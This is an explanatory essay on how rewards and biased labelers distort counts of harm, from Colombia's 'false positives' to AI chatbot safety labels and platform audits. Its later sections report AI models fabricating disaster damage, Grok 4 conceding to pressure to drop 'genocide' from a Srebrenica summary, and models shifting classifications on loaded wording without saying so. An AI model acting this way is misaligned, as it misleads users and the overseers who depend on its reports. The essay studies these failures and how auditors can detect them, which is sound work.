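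Colombia offers a clean comparison of labels before and after a reward, which Vietnam does not, because body counts mattered from early in that war. From about 2003 to 2008, under President Álvaro Uribe, the Colombian army rewarded units for killing left-wing guerrillas. Soldiers lured civilians to remote places, often with false job offers, killed them and reported them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives," although the killings and the false reports were deliberate. These soldiers murdered people to report them as kills, whereas the labelers in the chatbot example misreport harm that already exists.

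The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP, from its Spanish initials) is a tribunal created by Colombia's 2016 peace agreement. JEP (2021) reported at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008. Prosecutors had given the tribunal a list of only 2,248 for 1988 to 2014. Falah (2026), in *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives*, explains that the prosecutors included only cases that they had taken to court or were still investigating. Juan Manuel Santos, who became defense minister in 2006 and later president, blamed the pressure to produce body counts and traced it to what many called the "Vietnam doctrine."

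The rules were easy to abuse. A secret army directive of November 2005 offered payments for killing or capturing guerrillas. The payments were meant for outside informants, but some went to members of the armed forces. The directive capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. Soldiers didn't need a superior to authorize the operation beforehand, and they could justify a killing with intelligence they gathered afterward. Comparing the number of bodies with the number of weapons would have revealed little, because soldiers planted guns on their victims.

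Acemoglu and colleagues begin with a model of an officer who can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into faking kills. In simplified form:

rewarded result = real kills + α × fake kills

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily a fake kill passes for a real one. In the simplest version, where one kind of effort makes the other neither easier nor harder, the officer's best choice is:

effort put into fake kills = (size of the reward × how much the officer cares about it × α) ÷ cost of faking

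The model therefore predicts more fake kills where commanders have more to gain and where investigators are weaker.

To test this, the researchers compared Colombian municipalities from 2000 to 2010. The army had nearly tripled in size and had too few generals, so it put colonels in charge of many brigades. Colonels had more to gain from high kill counts because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. The researchers measured the weakness of courts by the share of complaints against public servants from 1995 to 1999 that concerned judicial officials. They took their record of fake kills from CINEP, a Jesuit research center that relied on news reports and local clergy rather than army figures.

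During the reward years, fake kills rose more in places where colonels led a larger share of the brigades and the courts were weaker. The difference disappeared after 2008, when the murder of 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, caused a scandal and the government ended the rewards. Real combat kills declined over the reward period, and security did not discernibly improve where colonels were more common.

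Acemoglu and colleagues caution that these estimates do not prove cause and effect, because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. The places showed no diverging trends before the rewards began, which supports the estimates. The data are far from complete. They include 1,513 victims from 1988 to 2011, less than a quarter of the tribunal's figure for seven of those years. If reports were scarcest where the courts were weakest, the true effect of weak courts was probably larger than the estimate.

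The history of one brigade supports the same conclusion. Its colonel set killing quotas and wanted to top the ranking of brigades by rebels killed. After a general replaced him and began investigating, the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year.

The national totals should have raised suspicion much earlier. Official figures implied that more than 50,000 guerrillas were killed, captured or demobilized between 2002 and 2007, although estimates put the number of guerrillas at about 15,000. New recruits could explain some of the excess, but hardly all of it.

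Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast's rule against paying for performance when the same person diagnoses the problem and cures it. Colombian soldiers decided who was a guerrilla, killed him and filed the report. An AI company would break the same rule if it paid testers for each harmful response they elicited and let them judge their own attempts.

### Five tests for drift

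Suppose an auditor sees the chatbot's count fall from 1,760 to 1,040 and doesn't know why. If the labelers kept to January's standard, harmful conversations of both kinds would have dropped by 41%, to about 1,180. Five tests can help the auditor distinguish a real drop like this from drift in the labels.

| Test | If harm really fell | If the labels drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel 200 borderline conversations from January | Labelers mark about 160 as harmful, as before | They mark about 40 |
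| Show labelers some of their own old cases without telling them | Changes go both ways about equally | Most changes go from harmful to harmless |
| Have outsiders label a sample from each month | Their estimate falls from 2,000 to about 1,180 | Their estimate stays near 2,000 |
| Compare the dates | The count falls when the chatbot changes | The count falls when the reward changes |
| Separate severe from borderline labels | Severe labels fall to about 470 | Severe labels stay at 800 |

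The most direct test is to relabel a fixed sample of old conversations. The conversations haven't changed, so any drop in the number labeled harmful must come from the labeling. The company should set the sample aside before it announces the target. It is better to have outside reviewers pick a few hundred borderline cases than to sample at random, because 10,000 random conversations would include only about 12 borderline ones.

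With such a sample, even a small drift is easy to see. Suppose 20 of the 200 labels change from harmful to harmless and none change back. If the labelers were merely inconsistent, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 20 going toward harmless would be:

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

This calculation fails if the sample contains only conversations that labelers originally marked as harmful. Every changed label would then lower the count, so ordinary inconsistency would look like drift.

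Labelers who know they are being tested may go back to the stricter standard for the day. Hidden repeats avoid this because the old cases are mixed into the normal workload, without dates or other clues that they are repeats. Some should reappear within a week and others after several months. The one-week repeats show how often labelers change their minds anyway, and any extra one-sided change in the later repeats is drift.

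Both tests compare the labelers with their own past, so they can't reveal labels that were wrong from the start. Relabeling by outsiders can catch these errors. In Colombia, a tribunal reviewed a representative sample of 796 deaths that 19 military units on the Caribbean coast had reported as combat kills between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 (76%) were illegal killings (JEP, 2025). The tribunal had chosen this region as one of six critical areas, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to the whole army. Soldiers can also avoid prison by confessing, which gives them a reason to tell the tribunal what it expects to hear, but this is unlikely to explain hundreds of cases.

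To detect drift, outsiders need to label cases from several dates without knowing each case's date. If the gap between their count and the company's stays the same, the two groups probably apply different standards. If the gap widens after a bonus begins, drift is more likely the cause.

Timing is easier to check because it needs no new labels. One Colombian soldier said that a kill earned his unit 15 days of vacation, and that soldiers tried to earn the time off as important holidays approached. An auditor of the chatbot could look for monthly totals just below 1,100, or for a drop in borderline labels in the last week before a bonus. But a company may also fix its product in time to meet its target, so a well-timed drop justifies a closer look and proves little by itself.

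Comparing severe with borderline labels has a similar weakness, because some real improvements affect only borderline answers. The test also fails if the labelers decide what is severe, since they can downgrade a case to borderline one month and to harmless the next. Severity should depend on something they can't easily reinterpret, such as whether a recommended dose would be lethal.

### Changes that no reward caused

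A count can also change because someone openly changed the definition, as Meta did when it loosened its content rules in January 2025. In April 2026, Colombia's tribunal raised its total from 6,402 victims to 7,837. Justice Info's *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military* reports that the tribunal had widened the period from 2002–2008 to 1990–2016 and received information from new sources. Uribe objected that the figure covered years when he was not president (Panza, 2026, *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*).

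Uribe was right about the years, but the tribunal had announced the change, so readers had no reason to mistake the extra 1,435 victims for a rise in killings. The two totals alone don't show how many of the added victims died between 2002 and 2008. When the definition and the sources change together, whoever is counting should also publish a new total under the old definition. An AI company can do the same by labeling one month of conversations under both the old and new rules. An announced change can still serve the company's interests, but readers can see and dispute it.

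Judgments can also shift without any reward or new rule. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. The same thing happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to resist it prevented it.

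This effect could hide a real improvement. Suppose the company fixes its chatbot and harmful conversations fall by half, to 400 severe and 600 borderline. As harm becomes rarer, the labelers start to mark 95% of borderline cases instead of 80%, which brings the total count to 970. If they also marked just 790 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, the count would return to 1,760 and the fix would appear to have done nothing.

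Relabeling old cases shows that the standard has moved but not why. To find the cause, the company can have a second group label the same conversations without a bonus. Both groups see harm become rarer, so a shift that appears only in the group with the bonus probably comes from the bonus. The same experiments are a reason to spread old borderline cases thinly through normal work, because a batch made up mostly of such cases could itself change how people judge them.

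### Better scores with the same content

A platform can improve its harm figure even if every label stays fixed, and relabeling old cases would not detect this. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study this problem for platforms that recommend posts and videos. Regulators in Britain and the European Union increasingly treat safety metrics as evidence that a platform follows the law. Suppose an auditor uses a detector to score everything the platform recommends from 0 to 1, and passes the platform if the average is no higher than 0.20. The same hateful message may exist in versions with different wording, captions or thumbnails. If the detector gives one version 0.95 and another 0.15, the platform can recommend the second and pass the audit, while users see just as much hate.

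Burnat and Davidson propose fixing this by publishing groups of equivalent versions and giving every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the message then score 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by swapping them. They prove that any lower scoring rule that treats equivalent versions alike must give some version less than its original score.

The repaired score also limits how much harmful content the platform can be recommending:

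harmful share of recommendations ≤ (repaired score ÷ α) + η

In this formula α has nothing to do with the α in the Colombian model. To find it, the auditor takes the highest detector score in each harmful group and picks the lowest of these. Any recommendation from a group labeled harmful therefore adds at least α to the total that the auditor averages. The other term, η, is an upper limit on the share of recommendations that carry a wrong harm label. In the paper's worked example, the score is 0.20, α is 0.90 and η is 0.18:

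0.20 ÷ 0.90 + 0.18 ≈ 0.402

A platform that passes this audit could still be filling 40% of its recommendations with harmful content. If the labels were perfect, the limit would be 22%.

Burnat and Davidson tested the repair on an invented catalog of four harmless items and three harmful ones, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version. A simulated platform chose whatever gave it the most engagement while keeping its score at or below 0.20. With ordinary scoring, everything it recommended was harmful. With the repair, the harmful share fell to 7.4%, and the platform lost about 18% of its engagement. Across 500 random catalogs, the average harmful share was 100% with ordinary scoring and 11.6% with the repair. The researchers gave every harmful item a low-scoring version that users liked slightly more, so these results show that the loophole can be large, but not how often real platforms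 use it.

The repair doesn't cover other ways to cheat. A platform might create versions that the auditor never listed, lobby for weaker rules or attack the detector. Burnat and Davidson also exclude relabeling of the ground truth, which is the kind of drift in the chatbot example. Their formula accounts for wrong labels only through η, which is hard to keep small because a platform can direct its recommendations toward items that the auditor has wrongly labeled harmless. An average accuracy of 95% therefore doesn't justify setting η at 0.05, since one mislabeled item could in principle receive every recommendation.

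The researchers conclude that auditors need an error limit for each version separately, and suggest at least three independent labels per version. Three would not be nearly enough for the worked example. If three labelers all agree, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is still 63%:

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Bringing it down to 18% takes 16 labels with no disagreements. Even then, the calculation assumes that labelers make mistakes independently, but labelers who share a bonus may all make the same mistake.

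The formula also becomes useless if the detector gives every version of some harmful item a low score. With an α of 0.05, a score of 0.20 limits the harmful share to 400%, but a share can't exceed 100% anyway. A platform could cause this unintentionally by training its detector on labels that had already drifted.

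## What one-sided labels do to a trained model

A model trained on labels that a bonus distorted will keep applying the distorted standard even after the company cancels the bonus. The damage from wrong labels depends on how many there are and, even more, on whether they all err in the same direction.

### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose the chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about fasting, and every such conversation is harmful. Tired labelers mistakenly mark 20% of these conversations harmless, at random. A simple model that learns the more common label for this kind of conversation will learn the wrong one only if the mistakes outnumber the correct labels. The chance of that is about 6% with five conversations to learn from, and about 1 in 2,700 with 25.

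If the labelers believe that fasting advice is harmless and mark 80% of it that way, the model has a 94% chance of learning the wrong rule from five conversations and a 99.96% chance from 25. More data makes this error more likely because a consistent labeling mistake looks like a rule in the training data.

Even random errors cancel only partly. A filter trained on the tired labelers' labels would estimate that fasting advice is 80% likely to be harmful. If the company blocks only conversations that score 90% or more, the filter would let all the fasting advice through. Rare kinds of harm may also have too few examples for the errors to cancel.

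Pooling many AI models' answers has the same limits. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed 27 models satellite and aerial images of intact buildings and asked whether they could see disaster damage. The models wrongly reported damage in 7.4% of their answers. When the request also gave the place and the date of a disaster there, without mentioning the disaster, the figure rose to 21.6%. A majority vote of the 27 models removed most of the false alarms that occurred without the place and date. But adding those details still raised the vote's false alarm rate by 12.3 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the average single model. The models had read about the same famous disasters, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

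### A perfect score that misses 40% of the harm

Suppose a test set has 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are harmful. The labelers mark 120 of these as harmful and miss the other 80, all of which contain fasting advice. The company has trained a model on the same labelers' work, and the model copies their judgments exactly. A second model, trained elsewhere, finds all 200.

| | Scored against the labels | Scored against the truth |
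|---|---|---|
| Copying model: harm found | 120 of 120 (100%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Copying model: false positives | 0 of 880 | 0 of 800 |
| Better model: harm found | 120 of 120 (100%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Better model: false positives | 80 of 880 (9%) | 0 of 800 |

The test gives the copying model a perfect score and ranks the better one below it. A company that used this test to choose between them would pick the model that misses 40% of the harm.

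Random misses would be easier to discover. If the labelers had missed 40% of every kind of harm, most labels for each kind would still be right, and a model with enough training data could learn to mark all 200 conversations. Its labels would differ from the answer key on 80 of them, and anyone who read those 80 would see that the labelers had made the mistakes. The copying model's labels always match the key, so there are no mismatches to give anyone a reason to check it.

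### Labels for a classifier

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and its partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their account, which Fortune (2024) summarizes, relies on anonymous Israeli intelligence sources. According to the account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, but its training data defined militants loosely and included some civil defense workers. The system then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.

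If those workers were among the examples of militants, the model would have learned to treat their habits and contacts as signs of militancy. A source quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that the system produced 37,000 potential targets at its peak, and that the number "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is." With a broader definition, the system began to return civil defense staff and police officers.

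The army disputes this account. In a statement quoted by the Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one, and that analysts must verify each target independently. In a reply to the *Guardian*, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." The two sides therefore disagree about whether the army trained a classifier at all, and outsiders cannot settle the question without access to the system. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the army's digital tools in Gaza use faulty data and inexact approximations.

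*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, repeats the magazine's claim that the army tolerated misidentifying about 10% of people. If the people who checked the system used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct identification, and the true error rate would be higher.

Researchers who publish their data can make a similar mistake, and outsiders can then find it. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) trained two models on 81,104 African events from the conflict monitor ACLED to sort events into six categories, such as battle, protest or violence against civilians. When tested on ACLED events from Nigeria and Cameroon, the two models chose ACLED's category for 94% to 97% of events, while four small general-purpose models did so for 62% to 79%. But ACLED supplied both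 the training labels and the test answers. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, notes that ACLED records too few events in countries with little media access. A model trained on ACLED would not be marked down for reproducing its gaps and errors.

One of the trained models, AfroConfliBERT, labeled Nigerian events as violence against civilians 31 percentage points less often when they involved state forces than when they involved other groups. Most of this gap must come from the ACLED labels, though Muki and Owolabi treat it as a bias in the model. The model disagreed with ACLED on only 28 of 1,000 events, with 500 in each group. Even if every disagreement widened the gap, they would account for less than 6 of the 31 points. Nigerian soldiers and police may really attack civilians less often than insurgents do, or witnesses may be more afraid to report them, and the model's score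 against ACLED would be the same either way.

### Death tolls in training text

Language models also learn disputed counts during pretraining, from huge collections of text that nobody has labeled for harm. The best-known test of this used GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked the model how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. They asked each question 50 times in the attackers' language and 50 times in the language of the people under attack.

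The death tolls were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, give or take 11 points, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take 12. Answers denying knowledge of a strike were also far more common in the attackers' languages, with 50 in Hebrew against 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish against none in Kurdish. A smaller rerun with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same trends.

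Steinert and Kazenwadel found that Arabic news reports gave about the same tolls as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which suggests that the model had not copied exaggerated tolls from Arabic media. The model's figures were higher than the news reports in both languages, so its lower Hebrew figures were on average closer to the recorded tolls. The researchers think the model confused individual strikes with deadlier ones or with running totals. A wrong number in a model's answer therefore doesn't prove that the training text was wrong.

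A lack of news reports may explain the denials. The researchers found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. When asked in Turkish about these strikes, the model often described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave. Coverage is also uneven between countries. Nemkova counted about 64 articles in English-language outlets for each recorded conflict event in Israel and 0.3 for each one in Myanmar.

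Newer models still give different answers in different languages, at least on political questions. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with Ukraine's side) to 100 (full agreement with Russia's), the average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The statements were about blame, sanctions and territory, so the test can't show whether the gap in death tolls has closed.

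Other results are less consistent, and they show that the language of the training text does not by itself determine which way a model leans. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that switching language seldom changed a model's position. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a model adapted for Russian supported the Ukrainian position more than average, while one adapted for Ukrainian supported it less.

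The strongest evidence that training text can shift a model's answers is an experiment by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training set matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. They then gave an older Meta model extra training on such material. After 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The experiment measured favorability, but a government that controls the news can also control which death tolls appear in it.

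### Wording at the time of use

A model trained on good labels may still classify an event differently when the description is reworded. Muki and Owolabi tested this by adding phrases to descriptions of conflict events and recording how often a model changed the event's category. Some phrases condemned the act ("unprovoked"), others made it sound legitimate, and neutral edits served as a control. The table gives the share of changed answers for Cameroon, with 95% intervals.

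| Model | Condemning wording | Legitimizing wording | Neutral edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 37.5% (23–54) | 10.0% (1–32) | 13.3% (2–41) |
| Mistral 7B | 32.5% (19–49) | 15.0% (3–38) | 13.3% (2–41) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% (7–33) | 20.0% (6–44) | 26.7% (8–55) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.0% (3–24) | 5.0% (0–25) | 6.7% (0–32) |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 5.0% (1–17) | 10.0% (1–32) | 13.3% (2–41) |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.0% (0–9) | 0.0% (0–17) | 0.0% (0–22) |

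The intervals are so wide that none of the differences from neutral edits is statistically significant. The paper's most striking figure, a 66.7% change rate for the phrase "violating human rights," comes from six tests and has an interval from 22% to 96%. For Nigeria, however, condemning wording changed 34.2% of OLMo's answers and 26.3% of Mistral's, both significantly more than neutral edits did. Legitimizing wording had no significant effect in either country.

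Some of the changes may be reasonable, since a human labeler would also learn something about the event from reading that soldiers used "excessive force". But a model's explanation will rarely show that a phrase changed its answer. When the general-purpose models switched categories in the Cameroon tests, their explanations usually included a new reason but mentioned the added phrase in only 8% to 18% of cases. Anyone who writes the reports that such a model labels, including an army's press office, could influence the count by changing the wording but not the facts.

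Users can apply pressure more openly. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations from four companies in conversations about real conflicts. In some, the user asked for "both sides" of atrocities for which international courts had already assigned responsibility. Five of the nine then failed 80% to 100% of the time, for example by treating an established crime as an open question. Grok 4's failure rate rose from 20% in ordinary conversations to 87%. In one conversation, it agreed to remove the word "genocide" from the title of a summary about Srebrenica and to present the courts' finding as one interpretation among several. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking failed 7% of the time with or without the pressure.

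Each of these rates seems to come from only 15 conversations, so when the result is 87%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested. Favoritism is unlikely to explain the main result, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest failure rate overall and the increase under pressure was very large.

Balance would have been the right response to a dispute that was still open, such as the toll of the Iraq war, but in such cases models can instead report only one side. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory statements, often in different languages, in a collection of news articles and asked about the disputed fact. GPT-5.2 gave only one of the two answers in more than 99% of 4,800 queries. They had asked for only a name, which discouraged any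 mention of the conflict, but in a smaller test without that instruction, models still overlooked most of the contradictions. An AI labeler that reads one report from each side of a war may therefore return a single toll without indicating that anyone disputes it.

### When a model labels the next model's data

Companies often train a model on labels from an earlier model because those labels are cheap. This can improve the data when the labeling errors are random. If tired people mislabel 20% of fasting advice, a model that has learned the more common label makes none of those mistakes, so the next model trains on cleaner data.

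When the errors are one-sided, the same process removes the evidence of them. Suppose people mark 20% of fasting advice as harmful and 80% as harmless. A model trained on their labels marks all of it harmless, so the next model learns from data in which no fasting advice is labeled harmful. An auditor could see the disagreement about fasting in the original labels, but not in the model's.

The loop can form even if people make every decision. Suppose the company sends its reviewers only the conversations that the filter flags. They receive 120 of the 1,000 conversations in the example, confirm that all 120 are harmful, and report that the filter is never wrong. The other 880 go into the next training set as harmless because nobody objected. The loop can also run through the open web, when someone publishes a chatbot's mistaken death toll and a later model is pretrained on it.

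Real loops may be weaker than this because companies add fresh human labels, and because a model may mark some fasting advice as harmful when it resembles other dangerous advice. Still, errors are harder to remove from a chain of models than from a casualty list. The people who keep a list can add a missing name as soon as they learn it, but a company that discovers the 80 missing conversations has to correct the old labels and retrain every model that learned from them.

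### Remedies and their costs

Correcting a one-sided model at the time of use tends to make it worse at its task. Chen and colleagues told their models to rely only on what the image showed, which cut the effect of the place and date from 14.5 points to 3.3. But the models' detection of real damage also fell by 21 points, because the instruction made them report less damage of every kind. Remedies that begin with the labels are more promising, provided the company has kept the information those remedies require.

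Separating labels by source is the easiest remedy. If in-house staff mark 20% of fasting advice as harmful and outside pharmacists mark 90%, the company can see the gap before it trains a model. The Uppsala program records similar uncertainty in its death tolls. According to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), when a source is credible but biased, Uppsala's coders enter zero as the low figure, a conservative estimate as the best figure and a fuller estimate as the high one. However, each source has fewer labels than the merged set. Sources may also cover different cases, so a gap between them doesn't always mean that their standards differ.

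Once a developer knows the sources, it can drop one. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the model's training text. The paper argued that Russian law suppresses competing views, so the text would not reflect what people in Russia think. In some languages, excluding state media would remove a lot of text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. The developer also has to decide which governments' media to exclude, and it may have a stake in that decision.

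If a company records which annotator gave each label, it can find out whether the misses come from everyone or from a few people, such as those on a bonus. Code numbers can replace names, but a person's pattern of answers may still identify them, which is a serious risk for someone who labels violence by a government or an armed group. The record is also of little use for rare harms. An annotator who correctly marks 80% of fasting advice will still miss at least three cases out of five about 6% of the time, so five cases are too few to accuse anyone. Comparing annotators also won't reveal a blind spot they all share.

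Withholding one source for testing is the only one of these remedies that directly changes the misleading score. If the company trains on its own staff's labels and tests on the pharmacists', the copying model's score falls from 100% to 60%. But the company can then no longer train on the pharmacists' labels, which may be the best it has. It also has to check that both groups apply the same rule; ACLED and Uppsala, for example, apply different ones. And if the company keeps adjusting its model until it scores well on the pharmacists' labels, the model will start to reproduce their mistakes too, and the company will need another source to find them.

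## Correcting a count with an independently labeled sample

If you know how often labelers err, you can correct their total without rechecking every case. Alkhuzai and colleagues corrected the Iraq Family Health Survey's count this way, using an assumed rate of unreported deaths. An AI company can measure its labelers' error rates rather than assume them, by having someone independent relabel a sample of the conversations.

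### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula for a labeler's count also works for rates. With r for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Subtracting f from both sides gives measured rate − f = (r − f) × true rate, and therefore:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

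Suppose the chatbot's labelers have a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. They mark 1,200 of the month's 2,000 harmful conversations and 499 of the 998,000 harmless ones. Their total of 1,699 is a measured rate of 0.1699%, and the formula recovers the true one:

(0.001699 − 0.0005) ÷ (0.60 − 0.0005) = 0.002, or 2,000 conversations

In practice r and f are estimates, and when harm is rare a small error in f can make the corrected figure badly wrong. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example with a rapid HIV test. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate study, the test missed 13 of 221 people with HIV and gave one false positive among 32 people without it. With those error rates, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7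 percentage points. Without that false positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%. A second false positive would have pushed it below zero, which is impossible and would mean that the error rates did not fit the survey.

### How the stake moves to the gold set

The formula is fixed, but whoever labels the gold set determines r and f. The table shows how the corrected count for the chatbot's 1,699 marked conversations changes when the company enters different error rates.

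| Sensitivity entered | False positive rate entered | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (true value) | 0.05% (true value) | 2,000 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 1,333 |
| 60% | 0.10% | 1,167 |
| 60% | 0.15% | about 330 |
| 60% | 0.20% | −503 |

The company could find that its labelers catch 90% of harmful conversations without fabricating any data. Suppose its own experts label the gold set and share most of the labelers' blind spot about fasting advice. Of the 800 harmful conversations that the labelers missed, the experts would call 667 harmless. By the experts' standard there are 1,333 harmful conversations, and the labelers caught 1,200 of them, or 90%. The corrected count is then 1,333, the same number the experts would have found if they had read all million conversations.

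The correction therefore replaces the labelers' standard with the standard of whoever labeled the gold set. If those people have a stake in a low count, the corrected total will be too low even if the company does the arithmetic correctly. It may also be more persuasive than the raw total, because it comes with a formula and a confidence interval.

### Where to look for misses

False positives are easy to find because an expert can read the conversations that the labelers marked, but misses are scattered among far more unmarked ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a case in which 13% of job postings are relevant and an AI labeler misses 55% of them. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction would depend on those 18. The paper recommends sampling marked and unmarked cases separately, and sampling most heavily where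 misses are likely.

For the chatbot, outside experts could read all 1,699 marked conversations and find the 1,200 harmful ones. They could then read 10,000 of the unmarked conversations and expect to find about eight harmful ones. Because that count is so small, the 95% interval for the total number of harmful conversations would be wide, from roughly 1,500 to 2,800.

Suppose the experts suspect that the labelers overlook fasting advice, and all 800 misses are in fact among 20,000 conversations about fasting. If the experts read 2,000 of those, they would find about 80 misses and narrow the interval to roughly 1,800 to 2,200. They would still have to sample the other unmarked conversations, in case their suspicion was wrong or incomplete.

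### How Pinterest measures harmful views

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), all Pinterest employees, describe it in unusual detail in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They measure prevalence by views, so an image that 50,000 people see counts 50,000 times, and unseen images are left out.

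Each day a program draws a random sample of posts, with better odds for those that have many views or that an existing safety model scores as risky. The calculation then corrects for these unequal odds. For example, a risky post that was ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary post with the same number of views gets a tenth of that post's weight. The risk scores therefore affect the precision of the estimate without biasing it. For three policy areas, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

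An AI labeler then compares each post with the written policy. Before Pinterest adopts the labeler for a policy, it tests the labeler on a gold set labeled by its policy experts and checks the labeler's prevalence figures against majority votes of three human reviewers. Afterward, people keep relabeling a random part of the daily sample. Pinterest estimates r and f from that part because it comes from the same sampling design as the data. The gold set would be a poor substitute because it probably contains far more borderline posts. In one policy area, a single human reviewer's false positive rate on the gold set was 2.7 percentage points higher than that of a panel of three AI labels, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If reviewers erred that often on ordinary posts, their false positives would far outnumber the real violations of any rare kind.

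Dobi and colleagues calculate how much even a very good labeler would overstate prevalence in a rare policy area. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the labeler has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million views, it would correctly mark 900 and wrongly mark 999. About half of its positives would be false, and the measured prevalence would be 90% too high.

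Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between AI and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect, typically 5% to 6.5% of the average. These thresholds are sensible because a correction based on a poor estimate of f can add more error than it removes.

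Two other choices tend to lower the figure. Pinterest's engineers tune the labeler's instructions to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level. When the measured rate jumps, they rerun the labels and send the most influential positives to the company's experts before accepting the rise as real. The experts check only posts marked as violating, so they can remove false positives but can't find violations the labeler missed. Both choices make statistical sense for rare violations, where false positives are the larger danger, but they also suit a company that would prefer a low number.

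Outsiders cannot tell how much this matters. Pinterest writes the policy, employs the experts who label the gold set, and keeps the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so readers have no harm count to check. According to Dobi and colleagues, most of the labeler's false positives are posts close to the policy line, where an expert with a stake has the most room to choose the label. The paper still gives other companies a good method.

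### Combining cheap labels with trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects a total without estimating r and f separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with cheap labels for every case and subtract their average error, which they measure on a sample that also has trusted labels:

estimate = average cheap label over all cases − average of (cheap label − trusted label) in the sample

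Suppose outside experts label a random sample of 10,000 of the chatbot's conversations and find 20 harmful ones, while the company's labelers had marked 17 of the same 10,000. The labelers' rate was too low by 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 percentage points. Adding that to their rate of 0.17% across all conversations gives a corrected rate of 0.20%.

The uncertainty in this estimate comes from the 13 conversations on which the two groups disagree (eight misses and five false positives). If the company used the experts' labels alone, the uncertainty would come from all 20 harmful conversations. For rare harms, then, cheap labels reduce the uncertainty if the cheap labeler makes fewer mistakes than there are harmful cases, which happens when more than half of the cases it marks are harmful.

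The table compares approximate 95% margins of error on the count of 2,000, each based on the same 10,000 trusted labels. The cautious labeler is the one described above, and the eager one has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Cautious labeler | Eager labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | ±880 | ±880 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1,020 | ±2,510 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±710 | ±1,990 |
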